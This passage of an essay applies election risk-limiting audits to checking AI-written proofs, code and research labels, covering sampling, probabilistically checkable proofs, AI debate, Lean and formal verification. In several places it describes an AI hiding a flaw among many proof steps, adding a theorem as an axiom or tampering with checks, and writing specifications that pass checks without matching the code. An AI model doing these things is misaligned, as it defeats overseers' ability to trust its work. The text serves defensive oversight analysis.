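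An AI system could hide a flaw in a proof in the same way. If it split the 200 steps into 2,000 smaller ones, with only one of them false, 20 checks would find the flaw 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. Each step would be quicker to read, but the checker would still have to read 95 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw.

### Repairable flaws

Some false steps in a proof do little damage. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes how researchers translated a published proof in quantum computing theory into a form a computer could check. The theorem required a parameter k to be at least md, the product of two other parameters, but a later stage of the proof needed k to be at least 400md. A typographical error had hidden the difference. The theorem's conclusion still held with the stricter requirement and some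 other repairs.

The 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 had flaws of both kinds. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing the proof, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

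Repairability is like a margin in that a theorem can survive some errors, but nobody can calculate it in advance. Auditors can calculate Ames's margin from the reported totals before they draw any ballots, whereas a checker can find out whether a false step is repairable only by trying to repair it, which may take an hour or prove impossible. The size of the error isn't a reliable guide either, since this wrong sign was about as small as an error can be and still invalidated three manuscripts.

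An AI system's good track record doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that nine in ten false steps in its earlier proofs were repairable, and that a new proof has one false step among 200, of which the checker reads 20. If the new proof resembles the old ones, the chance that the false step is irreparable and the checker misses it is about 9 percent. But the risk limit has to cover the case where the false step is irreparable, and in that case the chance of missing it is 90 percent.

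A full check of a proof can also settle less than a full hand count, which shows who won. If the proof fails, the check leaves the theorem neither proved nor refuted, so there may be no correct outcome to replace the reported one.

Checkers can also report flaws that don't exist. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from an internal model, and two reviewers reported what looked like a reversed condition in one of the proofs. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain that they withdrew the objection because the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. Their objection was reasonable for the altered formula but didn't apply to OpenAI's manuscript.

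### Several proofs of one theorem

An AI system could try to create a margin by proving the same theorem several times. With five proofs, the theorem is unproved only if all five are flawed. This is the test for at least r of W results, with r = 1 and W = 5.

Surprisingly, the extra proofs increase the checker's work. Suppose each proof has 200 steps and the checker draws separately from each. If every proof has one false step, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − b/200) multiplied by itself once for each proof. The workloads at a 5 percent risk limit are:

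| Proofs sampled | Steps read in each | Steps read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 |
| 2 | 156 | 312 |
| 5 | 91 | 455 |

The last steps of a proof provide much more evidence than the first. In a 200-step proof, finding no flaw in the first 100 steps doubles the evidence that the proof is valid. Finding none in the next 50 doubles it again, and so does each further halving of the unread part. A checker who spreads the work over five proofs does the least informative part five times, so it is better to concentrate on the proof that is easiest to read.

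A second proof can still be a good reason to believe a theorem if the two proofs are unlikely to share a mistake. One of OpenAI's August results refuted Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that for certain infinite groups, an algebra built from the group determines the group. Sienicki and Sienicki describe separate work by a mathematician named Zhou that also refutes the conjecture, so the case against it would no longer depend on OpenAI's proof alone. But Zhou found one pair of groups that share an algebra, while OpenAI claimed an infinite family, so Zhou's work doesn't confirm OpenAI's full theorem.

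How much confidence a second proof adds depends on how it is related to the first. Zhou worked independently of OpenAI's project but had help from an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Five proofs from the same AI system might all rely on the same false lemma, just as two of the withdrawn manuscripts relied on the construction with the wrong sign. The risk limit in the table holds even if the flaws are related, because it comes only from the random draws. Any further confidence depends on a judgement about how the system makes mistakes.

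### Rewriting a proof so that flaws spread

In a probabilistically checkable proof, the producer rewrites the proof so that a single flaw causes failures in many places. A small random sample will then probably find a failure.

The method relies on polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + x + 5. The degree of a polynomial is its highest power of x, which is 2 in this example. Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, it can't be zero at more points than its degree. The difference between two polynomials is zero wherever they agree, so two different polynomials of degree at most 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 values of x.

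Number the proof's steps from 1 to 200. From the steps, the producer builds a polynomial E(x) that is zero at a step's number if the step is valid and non-zero if it is false. One false step makes E non-zero at just one of the 200 numbers, so sampling those numbers would be no better than sampling the steps. But E is zero at all 200 of them exactly when it is a multiple of

Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2) … (x − 200).

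The producer must therefore also supply a polynomial Q for which E(x) = Z(x)Q(x). The checker picks a random x from a much larger range and tests whether the two sides are equal there. If any step is false, no Q can make the two sides the same polynomial. Suppose both sides have degree at most 1,000 and the checker picks from 100,000 values of x. The two sides can agree at no more than 1,000 of those values, so a single test exposes the flaw at least 99 percent of the time.

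As in a comparison audit, the producer has to commit to a record before the draw. Here the record is the full tables of values. The checker also has to test whether the tables come from polynomials of low degree and whether E matches the steps of the proof. These tests need more random reads and are the hardest part of the method to design.

Computer scientists proved the general result, the PCP theorem, in 1992. It applies to any proof written in a formal language, in which a computer can check each step. The producer can rewrite such a proof so that the checker reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the original was. The checker always accepts a correctly rewritten valid proof. If the theorem has no proof of the stated length, the checker accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever the producer wrote. Five separate tests reduce this limit to 1/32, or about 3 percent.

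Of the ways to create a margin, rewriting the proof comes closest to a risk-limiting audit. The guarantee is about whether the theorem has a proof, and it holds for any false theorem and any dishonest producer. But rewriting makes the proof longer, and the producer has to process all of it. Early constructions were impractically long. Later ones reduce the growth factor to a power of the logarithm of the proof's length, though with large overheads.

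The need for a formal proof is a bigger limitation. Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, with steps such as "by a similar argument", and somebody has to spell out such a step before a polynomial can represent whether it is valid. Once a formal proof exists, a computer can usually check all of it, so there is little reason to sample. Probabilistic checking is more useful when the full check would be too long even for a computer, or when the checker has much less computing power than the producer.

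### Having a second AI system look for the flaw

A checker who can read only one step of a proof would do better to let an opponent choose it than to draw it at random. In AI debate, one system defends a claim and an opposing system attacks it before a human judge. The defender splits the claim into smaller ones, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. If the opponent can find the false step, the judge needs to read only that step.

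The opponent may know that a flaw exists without being able to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. The defender claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A fast test shows both systems that the number isn't prime. But choosing the right range to dispute would require finding a factor, which could take far more computing power than either system has.

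In their alternative, the first system, the prover, still splits the claim into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of them and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The systems repeat the process on that claim, and a human judges the last one. If the prover bet in the right direction, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the estimator's error.

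The estimator can keep the prover from benefiting from a hidden flaw without finding it. Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gets little reward. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

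#### The stability condition

This protection has a drawback, because an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by assigning each part a small probability of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments that are ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

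In their example, two-thirds of scientific studies find that a drug works, so a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. In the worst case, either exactly a quarter are wrong or none are. If each favourable study has probability ε of being wrong, the majority then disappears with probability 4ε, so ρ is 4. The same calculation for Ames's 52 percent gives a ρ of 26. For any two-way vote with no blank ballots, ρ is 1 + 1/μ, so the stability condition essentially requires a large margin.

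A proof that depends on all q of its smaller claims has a ρ of q. In the worst case, at most one claim is ever wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them. If each claim is wrong with probability ε, the proof fails with probability qε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that their method saves work when ρ is much smaller than q, so an ordinary step-by-step proof gets no saving.

The reward signal weakens each time the systems split the claim. The guaranteed average reward for an honest prover is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of splits. A proof with 256 steps takes eight rounds of halving to reach single steps, and ρ is 2, so the guarantee is 1/512. Because the reward for a single round can be as high as 1, detecting such a small average could take many more debates than there are steps in the proof.

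The method fails safely because an unstable argument loses even if it is correct. But its guarantee is an average over many questions, because its purpose is to train AI systems to answer correctly. A mathematician who wants to rely on one theorem needs a limit on the risk for that theorem, which the average doesn't provide.

### Letting a computer check every step

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, each step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A small core program called the kernel applies those rules. If the 200-step proof is in Lean, the kernel can check all 200 steps without a mathematician reading any of them. This takes less work than having people read a sample, which could miss a flaw in the unread steps.

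Translating a proof into Lean used to take the most work, but AI systems can increasingly do it themselves. The model behind OpenAI's ten August results also wrote the formal versions. Checking the proofs doesn't require trusting the model, because Lean's kernel rejects a false step no matter who wrote it.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose an AI system tries to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but its file mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. Every even number is 1 plus an odd number, so the theorem has a one-line proof. Lean will accept this proof because every step is valid under that definition.

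Real mismatches can be much harder to notice. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative values, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula that looks the same as the published one can therefore mean something else. A theorem can also have conditions that nothing satisfies. "Every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime" is true, but only because no such number exists.

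A person therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. Sampling is not enough, because one wrong definition can ruin the result, just as one false step can. There is usually much less to read than in the proof. A proof with thousands of lines may have a five-line statement and a dozen new definitions, with the other definitions coming from a shared library that many mathematicians already use.

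The axioms need the same attention. An AI system could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for gaps to be filled in later. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, including the one behind this placeholder, so these problems are easy to find if somebody looks. Lean can also run custom code while it processes a file, so a checker who doesn't trust the producer should recheck the finished proof in a separate, protected program, using a statement the producer can't alter.

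Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the theorem in the Lean file, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement claimed in the announcement. Their study of 18 reports on OpenAI's ten results found no confirmed error in any main theorem. However, the reports varied in depth, and Sienicki and Sienicki had helped produce the reviews they were assessing. One reviewer found the written argument for a result about volumes too compressed to verify completely, even though all ten results had formal versions. A formal proof can show that a theorem is true without making the manuscript's explanation easier to follow.

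### Auditing a collection of proofs

Sampling works much better for questions about many proofs at once. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, and the 722 manuscripts reported results on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If about 45 percent of the manuscripts have formal proofs that a computer can check, roughly 400 do not.

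Suppose someone wants to know whether at most 1 percent of the 722 manuscripts are wrong. One percent is about seven, so the audit has to rule out eight or more. The item is now a whole manuscript, and a checker has to examine each sampled one in full. If eight were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 225 would miss all eight is

C(714, 225) / C(722, 225) ≈ 0.0495.

If 225 randomly drawn manuscripts all turn out to be right, the checker can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of the collection is wrong. This claim meets the requirements of a risk-limiting audit that a single proof fails, because it is about an average, has a margin, and counts each manuscript as at most one error.

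The audit would still take a lot of work. For a manuscript with a formal proof, the checker mainly has to run Lean and read the statement, definitions and axioms. Mathematicians would have to read the other 400 line by line. Setting the formal proofs aside doesn't help much, because showing that at most 1 percent of those 400 are wrong would take about 210 checks that find no errors.

A sample of 225 might also include a wrong manuscript. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew were 0.4 percent of the collection, well below the 1 percent limit, but a random sample of 225 from the original release would have had a 67 percent chance of including at least one of them. An audit designed in advance to allow one wrong manuscript in the sample would need a sample of about 340.

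Even a clean result wouldn't certify any particular theorem the checker hadn't read. After 225 clean checks, 497 manuscripts remain unread, and up to seven of them could be wrong without contradicting the audit's conclusion. Those could easily be the most important ones, since the hardest problems may have the longest proofs and the most places to go wrong. A journal could use the 1 percent figure to decide whether the collection deserves its reviewers' time, but a mathematician who wants to build on an unread theorem would still have to check its proof in full.

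## AI-written code

An auditor of a program that calculates pensions can sample its code, by reading randomly chosen lines or files, or its behaviour, by checking whether the payments to randomly chosen pensioners are right.

Sampling code has the same problem as sampling a proof, because one bad line can decide the outcome. Some defects are also missing code, which can't be sampled. If the AI system left out the rule for pensioners who live abroad, there is no line to draw, just as auditors can't draw a ballot that isn't on the manifest.

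Sampling lines of code also treats every line alike, however many people it affects. A wrong line that runs for everyone makes every payment wrong, while one that runs only for people born on 29 February affects about one payment in 1,461. Sampling payments at random is more likely to catch the defects that affect more payments.

### Sampling the program's behaviour

A sample cannot confirm that every pensioner receives the right amount. The auditor therefore chooses a tolerable failure rate, p₀, and redefines the outcome as "the program's failure rate in real use is below p₀". If p₀ is 0.1 percent, the program is like a tax measure that needs more than 99.9 percent of the vote to pass, with each correct payment counting as a yes vote. Because each payment can count as at most one failure, a sample can test this claim about the average number of failures per payment.

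The auditor has to draw the inputs from actual use, such as the agency's real case files. If the true failure rate is p₀ or higher, the chance of n random runs without a failure is at most (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Keeping that below the risk limit requires

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀).

For p₀ = 0.1 percent and α = 5 percent, n is 2,995. At this α, n is close to 3/p₀, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many runs.

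This test is the gambler's strategy of betting everything on each run, so a single failure ends it. The auditor could instead bet as if the true failure rate were 0.01 percent. A successful run then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.9999/0.999, and a failure divides it by ten. Betting on a rate of 0.05 percent is more cautious still, and a failure only halves the wealth. The number of runs needed to reach $20 is:

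| Failures so far | Betting everything | Betting on 0.01% | Betting on 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,327 | 5,987 |
| 1 | Never | 5,885 | 7,374 |
| 2 | Never | 8,443 | 8,760 |

Suppose the program fails only for people born on 29 February. Its failure rate is about 0.07 percent, so it meets the limit. But 2,995 random runs would include at least one of these people 87 percent of the time, and an auditor who had bet everything would then have to reject the program.

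The auditor has to decide before the test begins how many failures to allow. A test that allows one failure needs 4,742 runs. If the auditor starts with the 2,995-run test and switches to the longer one only after a failure, a program that fails 0.1 percent of the time gets two chances to pass, and the risk that it passes rises to about 7.6 percent.

When a program fails a test, the auditor also can't do the equivalent of a full hand count, because nobody can list every future use of the program. The auditor can only reject the program or send it back for repair. A repair can break something else, so the new version needs a new test.

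Somebody also has to know the right answer for each run. If a caseworker takes 20 minutes to work out a pension by hand, working out 2,995 pensions takes about 1,000 hours. Software can detect a crash automatically, but a wrong payment looks like any other payment. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls the kind of defect behind such a payment a logic bug, which breaks the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

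### Where random testing breaks down

A failure rate doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Suppose the program fails once in 100,000 payments. A test of 2,995 runs has a 97 percent chance of finding no failures, yet an agency that makes a million payments a month will have about ten. Those failures are tolerable if each one costs €100 but disastrous if each one erases the records of every pensioner. A bound on the failure rate limits the average loss only if the loss from a single failure also has a known limit.

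The agency can sometimes set that limit outside the program. If its bank refuses any payment above €5,000, and the program overpays in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, the average loss from overpayment is below €5 per payment. Backups can similarly limit the harm from lost records. The program under audit must not be able to change these safeguards.

Usage can also change after the test. Suppose the program always fails for people with pensions from two countries, who make up 0.05 percent of today's cases. If a new treaty raises their share to 5 percent, the failure rate rises a hundredfold without any change to the code. The auditor can allow for some such changes in advance by setting a stricter limit. If no kind of case will become more than ten times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold, so an agency that needs a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent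 should test for at most 0.01 percent.

Attackers are harder to allow for because they choose a program's inputs, whereas someone who rigs an election can't choose which ballots officials draw. If one file in a trillion makes the program reveal a password, random testing will almost certainly miss that file, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

#### Failure rates too low to test

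A common target for flight-control software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that software meets this target at a 5 percent risk limit would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical test could establish such a rate.

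They also rejected the usual shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the program and using the majority output. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in ten billion hours. But confirming that independence by experiment would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save. Assuming independence would be especially risky for two versions written by the same AI system.

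Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* using a Bayesian argument. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for the next 1,000 without failing.

One reply is that engineers often do have grounds for a stronger opinion. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo start from a prior probability that the program has no faults at all. Suppose that probability is 90 percent, and the program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. If it does have faults, the most pessimistic assumption is a failure rate that gives it about a 49 percent chance of surviving any 1,000 hours. A higher rate would probably have shown up already, and a lower one would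 matter less in the next 1,000 hours. The chance of a failure in those hours is then at most

(0.1 × 0.49 × 0.51) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49) ≈ 2.6 percent.

With the same prior, the pension program would need 747 runs instead of 2,995 if the aim is a 95 percent probability that its failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

The 90 percent prior is the weak point. A team that has written similar software for decades may be able to justify that figure from its record, but a newly released AI model has no comparable record. People who distrust each other may also disagree about what the prior should be.

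Much AI-written code doesn't have to run in real time, so computing power is less of an obstacle. If a run takes a millisecond, one processor can do three billion runs in 35 days. The difficulty is finding the right answers to compare the outputs with.

### Checking a rewrite against the original

When an AI system rewrites an existing program, the old program can supply the answers to check the new one against. A computer runs both on the same inputs and looks for differences, which gives the auditor something like a comparison audit without caseworkers.

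Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how the company used Claude to move its API, the main service through which customers reach its Claude models, from Python to the programming language Rust. The API's traffic had grown roughly 1,800-fold since early 2024. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. Establishing that the code could be trusted was harder, because users of a live service come to rely on quirks that no test suite covers, and it is difficult to write a complete definition of "correct". The company therefore used the existing Python service as the reference, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences.

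Hobbyists who used AI in 2026 to rebuild the source code of commercial video games had the same advantage, because they could check their work automatically against the finished game. In the strictest version of this hobby, the new source code must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original game, so a computer can compare every byte instead of a sample.

Most rewrites can't be compared so completely. In another Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of Python. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one, gave the same result on 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The other 0.05 percent, around 850 programs, were known edge cases. This is strong evidence about randomly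 generated programs, but people write different ones, so the rate of disagreement in real use could be higher or lower.

The reference can also be wrong. If the old pension program makes mistakes in 0.2 percent of cases and the new one disagrees with it in fewer than 0.1 percent, the new program could be wrong in up to 0.3 percent. A perfect match would mean the AI system had copied every mistake. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The work produced 418 bug reports about Python, and about 55 of the bugs could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Before those reports, a rewrite that reproduced the bugs would have passed a comparison with CPython.

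### Proving something about every input

Unlike random testing, a formal proof can cover rare inputs and those an attacker might choose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports such proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic did the work with a partner, Theorem.

The project started from fuzz tests that developers had already written for Google's OSS-Fuzz. These tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude replaced the observation that no crash had been seen so far with the claim that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. It then wrote proofs of these claims, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details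 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library, and took a few weeks.

OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof. A compiled program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat, where certain inputs caused a write past the end of a block of memory. Some of the proofs therefore apply to the repaired code and don't cover anyone still running the old version.

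The guarantee also covers only the listed entry points, in a simplified model of a computer that runs one thread at a time with a fixed amount of memory. The proofs don't cover bugs that involve several threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. They are also for RISC-V processors, while most servers and PCs use x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. The security companies behind it believe it is the first such proof published.

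The biggest gap for the pension agency is that these proofs mostly concern crashes. A program that paid every pensioner nothing would pass, as long as it exited normally. Claude went further with the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, and proved that the code conforms to the method's published standard, but most programs don't have such a precise standard.

#### The specification still needs checking

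Before anyone can prove that a program does what it should, somebody has to write down what it should do. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook recalls looking into collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drones. The formally verified software was guaranteed to work only under conditions such as two aircraft flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude, so the proof was of little use for drones in real flight.

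*The proof is in the spec* (2026), by Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, describes another gap. If an AI system writes its own mathematical model of a program, a proof about the model may not apply to the program. In one test, Claude was supposed to model Etcd, a database that keeps several servers in agreement using a published method called Raft. Claude produced essentially the model from the Raft paper's appendix, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on matching the real code. Anthropic's no-crash proofs avoid much of this problem by working directly on the compiled program.

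Sampling could help check the specification. Suppose the agency has a formal statement of the pension rules and a proof that the program follows them for every input. Caseworkers could then pick real pensioners at random and check whether the formal rules give each one the right amount. Finding 2,995 correct cases and no errors would limit how often the rules, and therefore the program, are wrong. If the AI system later rewrote the program, the new version would need its own proof, but the caseworkers wouldn't have to repeat their sample unless the rules or the pensioners had changed.

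### Relying on code that nobody has read

People are already reading a smaller share of AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of the code, and reached the goal in ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

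The company coped mainly by having AI systems review more changes. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Developers elsewhere also reported pressure on review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8 percent reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

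The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise at the company, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But he and his colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects and anything that makes the code harder to maintain. The company could learn more by sampling its changes in the same way as a collection of proofs. If reviewers closely examined 299 randomly chosen changes and none had a serious defect, the company could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all its changes had one.

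There is a serious argument that checking outcomes can't replace understanding the code, at least where mistakes can do a lot of harm. A specification never settles everything, so whoever writes the program makes many small decisions that nobody asked about. Testing and fixing the program removes only the errors that the tests can detect. People also look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them.

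Suppose an AI system writes the code for an experiment on whether a new training method makes models more honest. The code mistakenly counts unanswered questions as honest answers, and the new method makes models answer fewer questions. The program runs without errors, and the method appears to make models much more honest. More runs will seem to confirm the result, because the same code scores every run. If a company relies on this result to decide that a model is safe to release, it might discover the mistake only after the model has done harm.

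*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) offers the best reply, which is to have the AI system prove its code correct instead of asking people to review it. A proof checker rejects a bad proof however plausible it looks, and human-written code has many bugs too. People would then need to understand only the specification, which may be far shorter than the code. In the figures from He and colleagues, reviewers comment on only a fifth of the changes. This supports the reply in one respect, because a rule that people must understand all the code is hard to keep when they review so little of it.

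The reply works well for a file reader that must never crash, and for a pension program whose rules caseworkers can check against real cases. A rewrite with a trusted original may not even need a proof. The reply works badly for the honesty experiment, because a formal specification could easily contain the same mistake about unanswered questions. A proof would then show only that the code makes that mistake every time. The researchers could catch the mistake by scoring a random sample of the models' answers themselves. If they have only the program's final score, somebody has to read the code that calculates it.

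## AI-produced research conclusions

Suppose a town receives 10,000 written comments on a planned bypass. An AI system labels each comment as for or against the road and reports that 54 percent are against it. This conclusion suits a risk-limiting audit about as well as an election result does. The comments correspond to ballots, the AI system's labels correspond to the voting machine's record, and a person can reread any comment. The margin is 8 percentage points, so the majority disappears only if the system wrongly labeled at least 400 more comments as against than it wrongly labeled as for.

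The town publishes all the labels, draws comments at random and has someone read them. Under the Kaplan-Markov rule with a 5 percent risk limit, the audit can stop after 77 comments if every label checked is right. If one comment labelled as against the road turns out to support it, the audit needs 160 comments. At two minutes a comment, reading 77 takes about two and a half hours, while reading all 10,000 takes 333 hours.

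An AI system will probably misread comments more often than a scanner misreads ballots, so the auditor should bet more cautiously than the Kaplan-Markov rule does and adjust the bets as the audit proceeds. The table shows roughly how many readings the audit should need if the bet suits the errors.

| Wrong labels | True share against | Share of wealth to bet | Expected readings |
|---|---|---|---|
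| None | 54% | 96% | 77 |
| 5%, half in each direction | 54% | 55% | 230 |
| 10%, half in each direction | 54% | 35% | 400 |
| 3%, all in the finding's favour | 51% | 25% | 2,100 |

The direction of the errors matters more than their number. The errors could all favour the finding if, for example, the system mistook supporters for opponents when they listed the objections to the road before answering them. Even then, using the labels saves work. A polling audit, which ignores the labels, would need about 950 readings if the true share were 54 percent and about 15,000 if it were 51 percent, more than the number of comments the town received.

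The audit confirms only that most of these comments oppose the bypass. If the comments came from a random sample of residents, 10,000 would be enough to estimate the town's opposition to within about one percentage point. But people choose whether to write, and opponents may be more eager to. So if the town announces that most residents oppose the bypass, rereading the comments can't confirm it.

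### Correcting the percentage

The audit can confirm that a majority of comments oppose the road, but it does not correct the figure of 54 percent. Researchers who need a better figure can use the method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). It uses a small number of human readings to measure the average error in the AI system's labels, then subtracts it from the system's estimate.

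Suppose a person rereads 400 random comments. Of those labelled as against the road, 20 are really for it, and 12 labelled as for it are really against. The labels therefore overstate opposition by 8 comments in 400, or 2 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 52 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is

52% ± 1.96 × √(0.0796/400 + 0.2484/10,000) = 52% ± 2.9 points,

where 0.0796 is the variance of the errors in the sample and 0.2484 is the variance of the labels. If the 400 human readings gave the same estimate without any help from the labels, the interval would be ±4.9 points.

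A risk-limiting audit would still be inconclusive after these 400 comments. A gambler who bet a third of their money each time would have about $2 of the $20 needed. The interval is more informative at this stage because it suggests that opposition is between 49 and 55 percent. The method also works for medians and regression coefficients, which are hard to restate as assertions about an average.

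However, like an ordinary significance test, this interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. The method also has no rule for sending undecided cases to a full check. The AI system must not have learned from the human readings later used to correct it.

Poor AI labels can make the interval wider than one based on the human readings alone. If the AI system labelled comments by flipping a coin, its errors would vary more than the opinions themselves, and the interval would be about 40 percent wider. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by adapting to the quality of the labels.

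### How few data points a finding depends on

When a finding is about what the majority of comments say, its margin is obvious. Many other findings come from more complicated calculations, and researchers have developed several ways to measure how small a change would overturn them.

Medical researchers use the fragility index, the smallest number of patients in one group whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to lose its significance. Suppose that 5 of 100 patients die in a trial's drug group and 15 of 100 die in its placebo group. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 3.2 percent of the time if the drug had no effect. This is below the usual 5 percent threshold, so the result is statistically significant. If one more patient in the drug group had died, the figure would be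 6.3 percent, so the fragility index is 1.

The index depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is "the difference is significant", one wrong record could overturn it, and an auditor would have to recheck 190 of the 200 records for a 95 percent chance of finding that record. If the outcome is only "fewer patients died in the drug group", and each patient is listed in the right group, ten records would have to be wrong to overturn it, and rechecking 51 would give the same chance of finding at least one of them. But the second outcome is a weaker claim, because it doesn't rule out luck as the reason for the difference.

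#### Dropping data instead of changing it

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) measure the smallest share of a dataset that researchers could drop to reverse a finding. Suppose 1,000 households gained an average of $2 each from a loan programme, but one of them gained $5,000. The total gain is $2,000, so the other 999 households lost about $3 each on average. In a real study of small loans in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues found that removing one observation out of 16,500 could change whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative. Other results they examined survived the removal of 5 or even 10 percent of the data.

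The method calculates how much the result would shift if each observation counted slightly less, then drops the observations that matter most and runs the analysis once more. If the finding reverses, it depends on those observations. This avoids testing every possible removal. There are over a billion ways to drop four observations from 400, so testing them all at one second per analysis would take more than 33 years.

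This method falls short of an audit. It doesn't check the influential observations against original records, and they may all be accurate. It can also miss a smaller set that would reverse the finding, so the number it reports may be higher than the true minimum. An audit that counts disagreements, like the one Ek and colleagues designed for Scottish councils, needs a number guaranteed not to exceed that minimum, or it could approve a wrong outcome. Changing a value can also affect the result more than dropping it. A misplaced decimal point can turn a profit of $500 into $50,000, so the number of observations someone could drop doesn't limit how much one typing error can change the result.

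Still, the list of influential observations tells an auditor where to look first. The researchers in Mexico could simply recheck that one household's records.

#### Two votes and a leaderboard

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to public rankings of AI models. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two answers from different models. The site uses these votes to score each model, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often users will prefer one to the other. In an older dataset of 57,477 votes, dropping two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

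A ranking from MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to drop 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7 percent, to change which model ranked first.

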